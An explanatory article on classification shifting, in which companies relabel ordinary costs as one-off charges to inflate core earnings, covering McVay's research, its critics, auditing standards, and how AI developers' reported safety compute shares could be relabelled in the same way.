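# Classification Shifting and AI Safety Spending: How Costs Are Relabelled and Which Definitions Resist It

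## What classification shifting is

Classification shifting means reporting a cost or revenue in the wrong category so that a figure people watch looks better while the total stays the same. Accounting researchers have measured it in company accounts, and regulators have encountered it where a rule or reward depends on the size of a category. Anyone who reports how a total is divided can do it, including an AI developer reporting how much of its spending or computing goes to safety.

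A simple income statement shows how classification shifting works. An income statement records what a company sold, what it spent and what profit remained over a period, usually a year. It starts with sales and subtracts costs line by line to reach net income, the bottom line. Suppose a company has sales of 100 and closes a factory during the year. The middle column below has every cost in its proper place. In the right-hand column, the company has moved 5 of ordinary marketing costs into the one-off charge for closing the factory. For simplicity, both columns leave out depreciation, interest and tax.

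| | Correct | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of goods sold | 60 | 60 |
| Selling, general and administrative expenses | 25 | 20 |
| **Core earnings** | **15** | **20** |
| Special items (closing the factory) | 10 | 15 |
| **Net income** | **5** | **5** |

Core earnings have risen by a third, from 15 to 20, although the company has not sold more or spent less. Net income is 5 either way.

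*Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting* (McVay, 2006), which found signs of the practice in a large sample of company accounts, describes a similar real case. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, determined that Borden, Inc. had put $192 million of marketing expenses into a restructuring charge. Companies can also shift gains in the opposite direction. IBM netted gains from selling assets against its selling and administrative expenses, which made one-off gains look like lower running costs.

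### What investors read into each line

Cost of goods sold is what a company pays to make or buy the things it sells. Selling, general and administrative expenses cover most other everyday costs, such as sales staff, advertising and head office. Core earnings are the profit from ordinary operations, which the main studies calculate as sales minus those two lines, before depreciation and special items. They leave out depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on equipment, because a company that writes down the value of a factory has less left to depreciate, and its profit would otherwise rise with no change in how well it runs.

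Special items are charges or gains that arise from a company's continuing business and are either unusual or infrequent, but not both. Restructuring costs are the standard example; write-downs of unsold stock and losses on the sale of equipment are others. The company has to disclose them on a separate line or in the notes to the accounts.

The distinction matters because investors try to forecast next year's profit. McVay notes that lines closer to sales on the income statement tend to be more permanent. For example, a company pays for marketing every year but closes a factory only once. An investor who relies on core earnings and expects no second closure would forecast a profit of 15 from the correct statement and 20 from the shifted one. Stock analysts also tend to exclude special items from the earnings they forecast, so a company that moves a cost into special items can meet a forecast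 it would otherwise have missed. Missing a forecast can make the share price fall sharply, especially for a fast-growing company.

A manager could leave a recurring cost, such as a marketing bill, out of the profit figure in a press release without changing the income statement. This is easier than relabelling the cost, but investors can see the exclusion and may deduct the cost themselves. Including the bill in a restructuring charge hides it better, because it becomes part of a larger number that readers already expect to ignore.

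### Accruals and real activity

Accounting researchers call the misrepresentation or masking of a company's true performance "earnings management". Most of their work before 2006 dealt with managing earnings through accruals and real business activity. Both methods differ from classification shifting in their effects the following year.

Accruals are the entries that record income and costs in the period they belong to, regardless of when cash moves. Many of them rely on estimates. For example, a company that sells on credit has to set aside an allowance for customers who will never pay. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Earnings Management Accrual Real and Expectations Management* describes setting aside too little as a way to raise earnings. If the company in the example sets aside 5 too little, core earnings rise to 20, and this time net income also rises, to 10. The customers still don't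 pay, so the missing 5 appears as a cost in the next year's accounts.

Managing real activity means changing what the business does. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found evidence of companies discounting prices to lift sales temporarily, cutting discretionary spending, and overproducing. Overproduction raises reported profit by spreading a factory's fixed costs over more units, so each unit sold carries less cost and the rest is recorded in the value of unsold stock. Cutting 5 from a research budget has the same effect on first-year profit as the accrual trick, but no entry reverses later, and accounting rules do not forbid a company to do less research. The company loses whatever income the research would have brought in.

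The next table follows the example into a second year with the same ordinary business and no special items.

| Method, used in year one only | Core earnings, year 1 | Net income, year 1 | Core earnings, year 2 | Net income, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Classification shifting | 20 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Under-reserving by 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cutting research by 5 | 20 | 10 | 15, less any income lost | 15, less any income lost |

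After classification shifting, year two's accounts match the honest ones exactly. McVay describes this as the absence of any "settling up", because the company took no income from future years and gave up no business. It only relabelled costs within one year's statement.

Reporting core earnings of 20 instead of 15 raises expectations, so a return to 15 looks like a decline. To report 20 again, the company needs another one-off charge in which it can include 5 of ordinary expenses. It also risks being caught. Deliberate misclassification breaks generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the American accounting rules, and the SEC stated in 2000 that correct classification within the income statement matters as much as correct measurement. The SEC has since charged Dell, Symbol Technologies and SafeNet with passing off ordinary operating expenses as non-recurring ones, according to *Earnings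 Management Constraints* (Abernathy, Beyer and Rapley, 2014).

Another attraction of classification shifting is that it can be done late. A company has to cut research or discount prices during the year, before it knows its final result. It can adjust accruals after the year ends, within the limits of the accounting system. It can reclassify costs even later, because the amounts are already recorded and only their line on the income statement changes. Shifting also has no tax effect, whereas cutting research raises taxable income. Abernathy and colleagues found shifting more likely at companies where weak finances, a high proportion of institutional shareholders or a small market share made changes to operations costly, and at companies whose balance sheets left less room for accruals. Companies that relied more on operational changes or accruals did less shifting. These correlations across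 many companies are consistent with managers using whichever method remains available, but they cannot establish what any one manager intended.

### The conditions that invite it

Classification shifting can happen with items other than restructuring charges. Its first requirement is a rewarded category, one whose size makes the reporting organisation look better or earns it a benefit. In the example, the rewarded category is a cost, because a larger one-off charge makes the ordinary business look healthier.

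Shifting also requires that the boundary of that category be a matter of judgement. The loss on a sold building is hard to pass off as something else, but severance pay is easier to misclassify because a company that is restructuring also loses staff in the normal way. McVay also cites legal costs, which a manager can allocate too generously to a merger, and spending on the millennium computer bug, which might include the salaries of permanent IT staff. How easy shifting is depends largely on the default category, which takes every cost not shown to belong elsewhere. Someone has to justify putting a salary in the special charge if ordinary expenses are the default, but not if the special charge is.

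Making or testing that case requires records, which the reporting company holds. Its staff write the invoice descriptions and fill in the timesheets. An auditor may find that these records prove the company spent the money but are too general to establish what it was for.

Because net income is unchanged, auditors lose much of their reason to look for the shift. Audit procedures can find an expense that a company failed to record, but here the company recorded it. Auditors also apply a threshold of materiality, the size at which an error could affect the decisions of someone using the accounts, and the misplaced 5 causes no error in net income. They do watch for unusual changes in profit margins, but companies with large special items are usually doing badly, so even an inflated margin tends to be lower than last year's and the industry's, and it doesn't look suspicious.

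### Safety as a reported category

An AI developer's scarce resource is often compute, the use of computer chips to train, test and run AI models. A common unit is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does much of this work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan divides a developer's compute into three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability work, in the broad sense, makes AI models more capable or speeds up the development of more capable ones. Dual-purpose work serves safety as well as capability or product goals. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a paying customer.

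A safety share is the spending or compute labelled as safety, divided by a total that must be stated. The reference case in Gan's model allocates 50% of compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, so safety's share is 5% of all compute but about 9% of research compute. Anthropic used a narrower total of this kind when it estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

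A safety share meets all the conditions above. A high one earns credit with the public, and it could come to earn more if companies adopt the proposal in Dean and Larsen (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, to cut the portion of compute going to capability work, because they would then have more reason to label work as something else. Classifying the work takes judgement, since legitimate safety research can advance capability and, as Gan notes, telling the two apart is hard. The developer keeps the logs of which job ran on which chips, while outsiders see far less. Epoch AI, a research group, breaks down AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and a remainder, with no line for safety. Relabelling also leaves the total unchanged. If a developer with Gan's reference allocation relabelled a tenth of its capability research as safety, its safety share would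 double from 5% to 10% of all compute, though every chip would be doing the same work as before. No accounting standard defines AI safety spending, so no equivalent of GAAP forbids such relabelling. When Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) examined which AI costs and compute to count at all, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, even that question had no standard answer, and the only public guidelines they knew of came from an industry body. Developers could shift their figures in this way, but no public evidence shows that any has done so deliberately.

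### Honest disagreement and opportunistic relabelling

A doubtful label doesn't always mean that a cost has been shifted. Suppose a head-office lawyer spent part of the year on the factory closure and part on routine contracts, without keeping a timesheet. One careful accountant might charge 2 of her cost to the closure and another might charge 4, and both could defend the figure. Similarly, suppose an AI team trains a model to find mistakes in code that other models write. A researcher who worries about overseeing AI systems could honestly count this as safety, and a colleague who sells a coding product could just as honestly count it as quality control.

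Relabelling is opportunistic when a company chooses a cost's category for the reward it brings rather than for the work the cost paid for. Accounts do not record motive, so researchers look for patterns. Honest mistakes should occur in both directions, and a rule applied honestly should not change when the company has less to gain from it. Opportunistic choices should tend towards the rewarded category. McVay expected more shifting when a small shift could turn a missed forecast into a met one.

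These patterns can also have innocent explanations. A company that closes a poorly performing factory may have lower costs afterwards, and its core earnings could then beat expectations even if it classified every cost correctly. Vernando and Mustakini (2025), in *Earnings and cash flow management using classification shifting*, reviewed 92 articles and found that the opportunistic interpretation dominates the field. But they called for further studies to rule out other mechanisms that affect abnormal core earnings.

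AI safety spending has no long run of comparable accounts to search for patterns, so the definition matters more. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They ask that reasonable experts largely agree on how a definition sorts an activity, even when they disagree about how much the activity helps capability. They also ask that the definition hold up against companies willing to reframe their work to avoid the capability label. A definition could pass the first test and fail the second, because agreement among people with nothing at stake does not reliably show how the definition will hold up once a company has a reason to look for edge cases. Dean and Larsen warn that pressure to meet a target can also lead to misclassified capability compute without explicit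 deception.

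## Operating costs moved into one-off charges

Company accounts provide many years of comparable figures, which AI safety spending lacks. In a few cases, including Borden's, an investigator has identified the misplaced costs. McVay also cites an SEC complaint about Anicom, which put more than $7.65 million of expenses into a one-time charge in 1999. These expenses included a bank fee for breaching the terms of a loan, improvements to a computerised stock-control system and over $2.3 million of write-offs on unpaid customer bills. But the SEC chooses which companies to pursue, so its cases are a poor guide to how common the practice is.

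McVay tried to measure this shifting from published accounts alone. She used Compustat, a commercial database of US company accounts. Her sample covers 76,901 firm-years from 1989 to 2003, where a firm-year is one company's accounts for one year. Companies reported special items that reduced income in 31% of those firm-years, so they often had the opportunity to shift costs.

To detect shifting, McVay had to estimate what each company's core earnings should have been, because companies with and without special items perform too differently for a direct comparison to reveal it. Core earnings averaged −14.0% of sales where special items came to at least 5% of sales, and 9.5% elsewhere. Companies with large special items also tended to recover the next year. Shifting should have the opposite effect, making core earnings too high in the year of the special item and lower again once the shifted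 costs recur.

### Expected core earnings

Her estimate comes from a regression, a formula that summarises how core earnings varied with other figures across many companies. She ran it separately for 599 combinations of industry and year. When predicting a company's core earnings, she left that company out so that its own accounts could not influence the benchmark. She measured core earnings and accruals as shares of sales.

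The formula has six inputs besides a constant. Last year's core earnings matter most, because profit margins change slowly. Asset turnover is sales divided by average net operating assets. It tends to be high where margins are thin, and a restructuring can change the balance between the two. The formula includes last year's accruals, the gap between net income and cash from operations, because profit received as cash tends to last better than profit that rests on accruals. This year's accruals are a measure of performance, since they rise sharply in very good years and fall sharply in very bad ones. Sales growth is included because a growing company can spread its fixed costs over more sales. The last input equals sales growth for companies whose sales fell and zero for all others, because costs drop less when sales shrink than they rise when sales grow.

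The invented company that closed a factory reported core earnings of 20 instead of 15 on sales of 100. Its core earnings were 20% of sales the year before, and its sales have since fallen by 5%. The genuine closure cost of 10 is a write-down of the building, which used no cash, so this year's accruals are −10% of sales. The coefficients below are the medians across McVay's regressions.

| Input | Coefficient | Company's figure | Effect on expected core earnings, % of sales |
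|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.03 | | 3.00 |
| Last year's core earnings | 0.74 | 20% | 14.80 |
| Asset turnover | −0.002 | 2 | −0.40 |
| Last year's accruals | −0.18 | −2% | 0.36 |
| This year's accruals | 0.18 | −10% | −1.80 |
| Sales growth | 0.05 | −5% | −0.25 |
| Sales growth, if negative | 0.21 | −5% | −1.05 |
| **Expected core earnings** | | | **14.66** |

The company reported core earnings of 20, so its unexpected core earnings are about 5.3% of sales. If it had classified its costs correctly, they would have been 0.3%. Its margin is the same as last year's, so it looks unusual only when compared with the predicted margin.

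To tell shifting from a real gain in efficiency, McVay looked at the following year, when a real improvement should last and a relabelled cost should reappear as an operating cost. A second formula predicts the change in core earnings. It resembles the first, but adds the previous year's change in core earnings and uses the change in asset turnover instead of its level. If the company's second year has flat sales, no special items and no accruals, the median coefficients predict a rise of 0.3 points. But core earnings fall from 20 to 15 as the marketing costs return to their proper line, so the unexpected change is −5.3 points.

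### From one company to an average

In a further regression across her whole sample, McVay found that unexpected core earnings rose by 2.2 cents with each extra dollar of special items. From this she estimated that, across the sample rather than at any single company, about 2.2% of special items are really ordinary operating costs. That works out at $287,000 per firm-year, or roughly half a cent a share. For the 8,043 firm-years with special items of at least 5% of sales, it comes to $1.66 million, or almost three cents a share, which is enough for a manager to make up a one-cent shortfall against a forecast.

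The relationship between special items and unexpected core earnings is statistically significant but very weak. Special items account for 0.03% of the variation in unexpected core earnings.

The reversal in the following year was smaller, at 1.0 cent per dollar. McVay suggests that some companies had also put part of the next year's costs into the charge, which would delay the reversal. Others reported another special item and could shift costs again. Companies without a second special item showed a reversal of 2.6 cents per dollar, slightly more than the original effect, while the average reversal among those with one was indistinguishable from zero. Eastman Kodak, for example, reported "nonrecurring" losses in ten of 12 years. A company like that could put the same costs in the special charge every year, and its inflated margin would become the formula's baseline. McVay regards her estimate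 as a lower bound for this reason.

McVay tested whether companies shifted more costs when doing so helped them meet a forecast. In a sample of 42,464 firm-years, she compared companies that matched the analyst forecast or beat it by one cent with the rest. Her coefficients imply that shifted costs made up about 4.2% of special items at the companies that just met the forecast and 1.5% at the others. The figure was 16.2% for the high-growth companies that just met it, a group of 4,800 firm-years in the top fifth by market value relative to book value. Once McVay separated these out, the other companies that just met their forecasts showed no extra shifting. The effect also disappeared when she widened the group to every company that met its forecast by any margin, which is evidence against good performance alone producing it.

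Compustat combines many kinds of special item, including some in which a company would struggle to hide an ordinary cost such as marketing. McVay therefore read the annual reports and earnings announcements for 190 firm-years of S&P 500 companies between 1996 and 2000, all with special items of at least 5% of sales. She separated out losses on asset sales and write-offs of property, equipment and goodwill, which is the premium a company pays in a takeover above the value of the identifiable assets. Each dollar of the remaining special items was associated with 27 cents of unexpected core earnings, and 13 cents reversed the next year. The items she had separated out showed no significant effect in the first year and a further improvement in the second, which is the pattern expected if selling assets or closing operations brought real gains. This is the most persuasive of her tests, because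 a formula that misjudged struggling companies should produce errors for both kinds of charge. However, the sample is small and covers only very large companies.

### The trouble with accruals

The method's weak point is its use of this year's accruals. The invented company's factory write-down is an accrual because it reduced net income by 10 without using cash. In the table, it lowers expected core earnings by 1.8 and so raises unexpected core earnings by 1.8, even if the company has shifted no costs. The 1.8 deduction is right if the write-down is as bad a sign for the ordinary business as an equal fall in other accruals would be. If it is a milder sign, larger special items will produce larger unexpected core earnings even without any shifting.

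McVay raised this problem herself and re-estimated her formulas with narrower versions of accruals. The results are in cents per dollar of special items.

| Accruals in the formula | Unexpected core earnings, same year | Unexpected change, next year |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.4 | +6.0 |
| Accruals before special items | −6.9 | +5.2 |
| All except estimated special-item accruals | −3.2 | +1.0 |
| All accruals (her main version) | +2.2 | −1.0 |

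Only the last row has the signs expected from shifting. McVay argues that a formula without full accruals predicts core earnings that are too high for companies in trouble. Their actual earnings then fall far short of the prediction, which hides a small amount of shifting. Some of her other results fit this account. When she removed accruals but allowed companies with non-negative core earnings to differ from the rest, the estimate for those companies was +4.1 cents. The hand-collected sample still showed a reversal without accruals, although the first-year effect became only weakly significant. Even so, a finding whose sign depends on one control variable needs support from a different formula.

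Fan, Barua and colleagues (2010), in *Managing Earnings Using Classification Shifting*, supplied a model of core earnings that does not depend on the accruals within special items, so a write-down cannot lower the benchmark in the way just described. Using quarterly accounts, they found that shifting was more likely in the fourth quarter than in earlier ones. They also found more of it where managers appeared to have less room to adjust accruals, and where it helped a company reach any of several earnings targets. Abernathy and colleagues suggest that the timing may arise because auditors examine the year-end accounts but not the interim ones, which makes accruals harder to manage in the last quarter.

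But a difference between quarters can have an innocent cause. *The Fourth Quarter Earnings Effect* reports that fourth-quarter earnings behave unusually, especially at smaller companies, mainly because of estimated expenses. Its evidence suggests that the cause is low investment in cost estimation and internal information systems rather than earnings management. This does not overturn Fan and colleagues' result, because the paper studies the level of earnings, while they studied how core earnings move with special items. But any formula for quarterly core earnings has to account for the many companies that correct their earlier estimates in the fourth quarter.

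Abdalla and Clubb (2024) tested the objection more directly in *Classification shifting using income-decreasing special items*. Their improved model could check for bias from accruals while controlling for other measurement errors. They found strong evidence of shifting and rejected the hypothesis that including accruals causes bias. Their estimates of shifted costs also helped to forecast later earnings in the way that genuinely shifted costs should. Together with Fan and colleagues' work, these results make it hard to dismiss McVay's main finding as a product of accruals, although the size of the effect is less certain.

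### Real cuts and honest labels

Suppose the invented company had shifted nothing and had instead cut its marketing by 5 for one year. Its core earnings would again be 20, and they would return to 15 when it resumed the spending. The two formulas would again give 5.3 and −5.3. Struggling companies are more likely than others both to make such cuts and to report special items, so real cuts could produce the whole pattern across a large sample.

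McVay checked for this by splitting her sample into five groups based on performance. She found signs of shifting in all five, whereas emergency cuts should appear mainly in the weakest. Her results also held when she controlled for changes in research and development spending, but companies can cut other costs too, and many do little research.

In *Classification Shifting*, Nagar and Sen (2016) used accounts from 1990 to 2010 and still found shifting after controlling for managers' actions that affect discretionary spending and stock levels. Their model also explained and forecast core earnings better than McVay's. They concluded that her model seems to overstate the amount of shifting because it doesn't allow enough for poor performance. Their model detected shifting in the kinds of special item most open to it, where hers detected none. This weakens the support from her 190 hand-collected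 firm-years, though not the general conclusion. They also found that shifting increased in 2001–2010.

Their criticism matters for research that reuses the original method. *Do financially distressed firms misclassify core expenses?* applies it to US companies from 1989 to 2010 and reports that distressed ones are more likely to shift costs to reach earnings benchmarks. Nagar and Sen found the method least reliable for distressed companies. The special items involved include goodwill impairments, which McVay had treated as unsuitable for hiding operating costs. An association with these impairments might mean that managers are more inventive than she assumed, or that the formula is picking up distress.

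*A Theory of Classification* (Stecher and Penno, 2019) questions whether the usual reporting patterns indicate manipulation. In its model, a company knows how long each gain or loss is likely to last, but investors don't. The company can choose any cut-off between core and special items, as long as every core item is more persistent than every special one. An outside authority can enforce that ranking even though it can't measure persistence exactly.

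A company with a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 has a net income of zero. At a discount rate of 10%, an item of 1 is worth 1 if it never recurs and 11 if it recurs forever. If the gain is more persistent, the company can report it as core and the loss as special. Investors who know that the more persistent item belongs in core then value the company at about 3.3. A company whose loss is more persistent cannot report the same way without breaking that rule. If it reports the loss as core and the gain as special, investors value it at about −3.3. Losses therefore collect among special items even though no company has misreported anything.

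The model explains why special items are mostly losses better than it explains McVay's results, because it covers a single report and so has no following year in which costs come back. But since the cut-off can move, an honest company could still produce the same pattern. It could rank a fairly persistent cost below all its others, report it as special, and then incur it again the next year. Borden's marketing expenses are harder to explain this way, and Stecher and Penno set isolated examples aside. They advise against basing policy on the presumption that classification shifting is earnings management. They also show that once a company has more than seven items, investors learn more from the full ranking than from a fixed cut-off applied to each item.

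### When companies shift more

Even if the average amount shifted is uncertain, differences between companies can show what encourages shifting. Abernathy and colleagues found that shifting is more likely where other methods of managing earnings are constrained, which fits with what Fan and colleagues found for accruals. One constraint Abernathy and colleagues identified is an analyst's forecast of cash flow. When a company's earnings and cash flow both have published forecasts, a widening gap between them draws attention. That gap consists of accruals, so raising earnings through accruals widens it, while moving a cost between lines does not change it.

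They repeated the analysis on companies with the strongest apparent motive to manage earnings: those that met or beat the analyst forecast by no more than two cents a share, reported a profit of under two cents, or improved on the previous year by under two cents. Constraints on accruals and on real activity were both still associated with more shifting. They had also expected companies with a large audit firm to shift more, because large firms restrict accruals. But Stecher and Penno cite the study as evidence that these auditors do not systematically alter classifications.

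Looser rules may have a similar effect. In Britain, a change of accounting standards made the disclosure of non-recurring items less regulated. A British paper with the same main title as Fan and colleagues', *Managing earnings using classification shifting*, compares the two regimes. Earlier research had found only weak evidence of misclassification under the old rules, while under the new ones managers were more likely to use their discretion over non-recurring items. Other things changed over the same years, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules. But the difference is what one would expect if the definition of a category affects how much people put into it.

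*Detecting Opportunistic Special Items* (Cain, Kolev and McVay, 2018) describes a dramatic rise in the frequency of special items, which gives companies more opportunities to shift costs. The paper treats special items as a place for recurring expenses from past and future years as well as the current one, a broader view than the same-year shifting that McVay first measured. Abernathy and colleagues also cite evidence that companies move operating costs into discontinued operations, the line for businesses they have sold or closed.

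### Whether investors are misled

A shifted cost misleads investors only if they fail to allow for it. They may notice that core earnings are higher than expected but be unable to tell why, since a manager can attribute the improvement to the restructuring. McVay looked for signs of investor disappointment in share prices over the 12 months beginning four months after the end of the financial year. A portfolio built to exploit the combination of high unexpected core earnings and large special items would have earned 9.6%, although the result was only weakly significant. For 1996 to 2002, when investors were paying more attention to adjusted earnings figures, the return was 19.1%. These results cover companies that analysts follow, and they lost statistical significance when McVay included all the others.

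Alfonso, Cheng and Pan found stronger evidence in *Income classification shifting and mispricing of core earnings* (2015). They compared how persistent investors expected core earnings to be with how persistent they turned out to be. Investors overestimated this persistence at companies that had shifted costs. Higher core earnings were also followed by worse returns at these companies than at others. The researchers concluded that investors overprice the core earnings of companies that shift costs.

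Abdalla and Clubb reached a different conclusion after separating the estimated shifted costs from the rest of each company's special items. They found that investors priced the shifted costs in a broadly rational way. The pricing of the other special items showed possible signs of irrationality, but further analysis suggested that compensation for risk was the more likely cause. The studies disagree partly because they interpret high or low returns differently. Returns can differ between companies because their risks differ, even when investors have not been misled.

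Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Abernathy and colleagues cite British research in which companies that met forecasts by shifting costs received a smaller market reward than those that genuinely met them, so investors there seem to have recognised some of the shifting. *Do Investors Price Classification Shifting?* (Bansal and Ali, 2025) found that expense shifting had inconsistent effects on share prices in India. Mispricing was weaker at companies with stronger governance, measured by how often the board and audit committee met and the proportion of independent directors.

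Vernando and Mustakini reviewed 92 articles in 2025 and found far more work on what leads companies to shift costs than on what happens afterwards. They also ask researchers to deal with endogeneity, the problem that companies that shift costs already differ from those that don't. Financial trouble, for example, might cause a company both to shift costs and to lose value the following year, and a study that compared the two groups could mistake that loss for investors discovering the shifting. Share prices therefore provide weaker evidence than the accounts do. A good deal of research finds that companies shift costs, but whether this fools investors is not settled.

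### Why the method identifies no single cost

McVay's method needs a large number of companies because the shift it measures is far smaller than the formula's ordinary errors. For firm-years with large special items, which averaged 22.2% of sales, her 2.2% estimate implies a shift of about half a percent of sales. Half of all firm-years in her sample had unexpected core earnings between −3.3% and 4.4% of sales, and a quarter were higher. The invented company, at 5.3%, would fall in that top quarter along with about 19,000 real firm-years. Some of those companies had shifted costs, and others had found a cheaper supplier or raised their prices. Averaging over thousands of companies can reveal a small tendency that no single company's accounts would show.

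McVay's test also required at least 15 companies in an industry each year, and accounts for the years before and after the one being tested. The relationships in the formula must be stable enough for a company's past margin to be a fair guide to its present one. A business that is changing quickly will have large unexpected earnings even if it has not shifted any costs. The AI developers that might publish a safety share would be too few to meet McVay's minimum, and their spending has not been stable enough to provide a baseline.

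Better classification by outsiders only partly solves the problem. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Core Earnings* (2021) describes a measure built on data from an independent research firm, which should make it less prone to managers' biases than companies' own adjusted figures. The measure starts from net income and adds back costs that are temporary or incidental to the main business, including those of acquisitions, legal events and restructuring. But if a company has put marketing costs into a restructuring charge and the notes don't reveal it, an outside analyst will add them back with the rest of the charge. To find the 5 of marketing costs in the invented company's charge of 15, the analyst would need the invoices and payroll records behind it.

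## How auditors look for misclassified costs

Auditors can demand the invoices and payroll records that an outside analyst never sees. Suppose the invented company's closure charge of 15 combines a genuine write-down of 10 with an advertising agency's bill of 5 for what the agency calls "transition communications". The bill might belong in the charge if the agency wrote to staff and suppliers about the closure, but it belongs with selling, general and administrative expenses if the agency ran the usual autumn advertising. The bank statement confirms that the company paid the agency 5, but doesn't show which work the payment was for.

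### Following the agency's bill

The auditor can begin with the company's written policy on one-off charges. If the policy admits only costs that the company would have avoided by keeping the factory open, it rules out the autumn advertising. A policy that admits "costs related to the reorganisation" is much less useful, because a manager could argue that the advertising reassured customers while the company reorganised. The auditor can also object to the policy itself. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), the British edition of the international standard on errors that auditors find, treats an inappropriate accounting policy as a source of misstatement. Even with a strict policy, which establishes what the agency's work would have to be, the auditor still needs evidence of what the agency did.

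Someone at the company also had to approve the bill and its cost code, and the auditor can test whether they did and whether they knew enough to judge the category. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for public company auditors, says the precision of a management review depends partly on how far the figures are aggregated and what triggers an investigation. A finance director who compares only the total closure charge with its budget will not notice the agency's bill if the budget already includes it. Even a closer review would show only that an employee accepted the label, and that employee may also want higher core earnings.

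Evidence is mixed on whether internal controls prevent classification shifting. Zhang (2010), in *Auditors' Reactions to and Companies' Control of Classification Shifting*, found no relationship between material weaknesses in internal control and shifting at US companies. Luo, Yu and Jin (2026), in *The effect of client-auditor mismatches on earnings management using classification shifting*, found that strong internal control constrained shifting at Chinese companies.

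Contracts and time records come closest to showing what a cost was for. A three-year contract with the agency for seasonal advertising suggests that the closure label is wrong. A contract that was signed the week after the board decided to close the factory, and that lists letters to suppliers, supports the label. The auditor can also ask to see the letters or the adverts. Payroll is harder to check because a marketing manager's employment contract won't mention the closure. Only her time records could show how she divided her year, and they are weak evidence if she filled them in from memory in December. *AS 2810*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on evaluating audit results, requires auditors of US listed companies to corroborate management's explanations of significant unusual items, and to do more work if the answers are implausible or imprecise.

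The accounting system may also hold a record of the label changing. Most journal entries, the records that put amounts into accounts, come automatically from purchasing or payroll systems, but staff can enter others by hand. Suppose a bookkeeper coded the agency's bill to marketing in November, and a finance manager moved it to the closure charge in January, once the preliminary results were in. An auditor who extracts every manual entry that moves costs from ordinary expenses to the charge will find this one, with its date and the manager's user name. The PCAOB standard requires auditors to consider last-minute adjustments that significantly affect results when they assess the risk of fraud. But accountants also make late entries to fix honest mistakes, and the bookkeeper may have chosen the wrong account in November. The test would also miss a bill that went straight to the closure charge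 because someone had told the agency how to describe its work.

Finally, the auditor compares the accounts with earlier periods. The company's overall margin is the same as last year's, so comparing costs by supplier is more useful. If the agency has billed about 5 every autumn for three years, and only this year's bill is in a one-off charge, the auditor has good reason to ask why. Bills that arrive after the year ends may also help, since work on the closure should stop once the factory has shut. But the company might really have cancelled its autumn advertising and hired the same agency to handle the closure. Comparing periods also shows nothing unusual if a company shifts the same cost every year.

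### Correcting the error or waiving it

If the auditor finds that the agency ran the autumn advertising, ISA 450 requires the auditor to record the error unless it is clearly trivial, tell the managers responsible and ask them to correct it. The standard distinguishes errors of fact from disputes over management's judgement, and including a bill for adverts when the policy excludes advertising is an error of fact. The auditor may also have to estimate errors in unchecked records. For example, if a sample of invoices worth 10 contains 1 of misplaced costs, and the full set is worth 50, a simple projection puts the misplaced costs in the full set at 5.

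If managers refuse to correct an error, the auditor has to understand why and then decide whether the uncorrected errors are material, separately or together. The auditor also reports them to the people who oversee management, such as an audit committee, and asks again for a correction. Managers must state in writing whether they believe the remaining errors are immaterial, and can add that they don't consider an item an error. If the auditor agrees that the errors are immaterial, the company can publish its accounts without correcting them.

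*The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper) examines how often managers recorded or waived auditors' proposed corrections in a large sample of PCAOB-inspected audits. Waived corrections were associated with material misstatements and with incentives to meet or beat earnings targets. The study covers corrections of every kind, so it doesn't give a rate for classification errors. It does suggest that managers are not neutral in choosing which errors to leave uncorrected, and the PCAOB standard treats selective correction as a form of management bias.

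### Why an error that leaves profit unchanged may be immaterial

Both the British and the American standards include wrong classification in their definitions of a misstatement, so the misplaced 5 is a misstatement even though net income is right. It may still be immaterial. The Financial Reporting Council's standard lets auditors judge a classification error immaterial even when it exceeds the threshold for other misstatements. The standard's example is a small amount on the wrong line of the balance sheet that affects neither the income statement nor any key ratio. The reasoning is that a reader who relies on total profit or total assets would make the same decision if the amount were on the right line.

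A common rule of thumb sets the materiality threshold at 5% of pre-tax profit. In *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, Choudhary and colleagues found that auditors don't simply follow such rules, and that their thresholds vary with a company's income, revenue and assets. The invented company has a profit of 5 and pays no tax, so the rule would give a threshold of 0.25. The misplaced cost of 5 is 20 times that threshold, but it doesn't change profit.

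ISA 450 limits this latitude by requiring auditors to consider how a classification error affects subtotals, key ratios and loan covenants (conditions a borrower has promised to meet). Shifting the agency's bill raises core earnings by a third, which would be hard to dismiss. But many income statements don't print core earnings as a subtotal, so an auditor who checked only the printed subtotals could miss the effect. The average shift is also much smaller. McVay's estimate of 2.2% of special items would be 0.22 on the genuine closure cost of 10, which would raise core earnings from 15 to 15.22, or by about 1.5%.

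American guidance gives auditors several reasons to take even the smaller shift seriously. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) describes a company whose errors overstate net income by 4%, and whose managers and auditor call the errors immaterial because no item is misstated by more than 5%. The SEC's staff reject that reasoning. They accept a percentage test as a first step, but require the auditor to consider other factors too, such as whether the error hides a missed forecast, masks a trend or triggers a bonus. If analysts had forecast core earnings of 15.2, a shift of 0.22 would make a company that missed the forecast appear to have met it. The PCAOB standard lists misclassification between recurring and non-recurring items among the factors that bear on materiality.

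Intent also matters. According to the bulletin, a deliberate error isn't automatically material, but managers who misstate a figure to manage earnings presumably believe investors will care about it. Even an immaterial error may be unlawful if it is deliberate, because US securities law requires listed companies to keep records that are accurate in reasonable detail. The bulletin sets out the staff's views and is not a rule.

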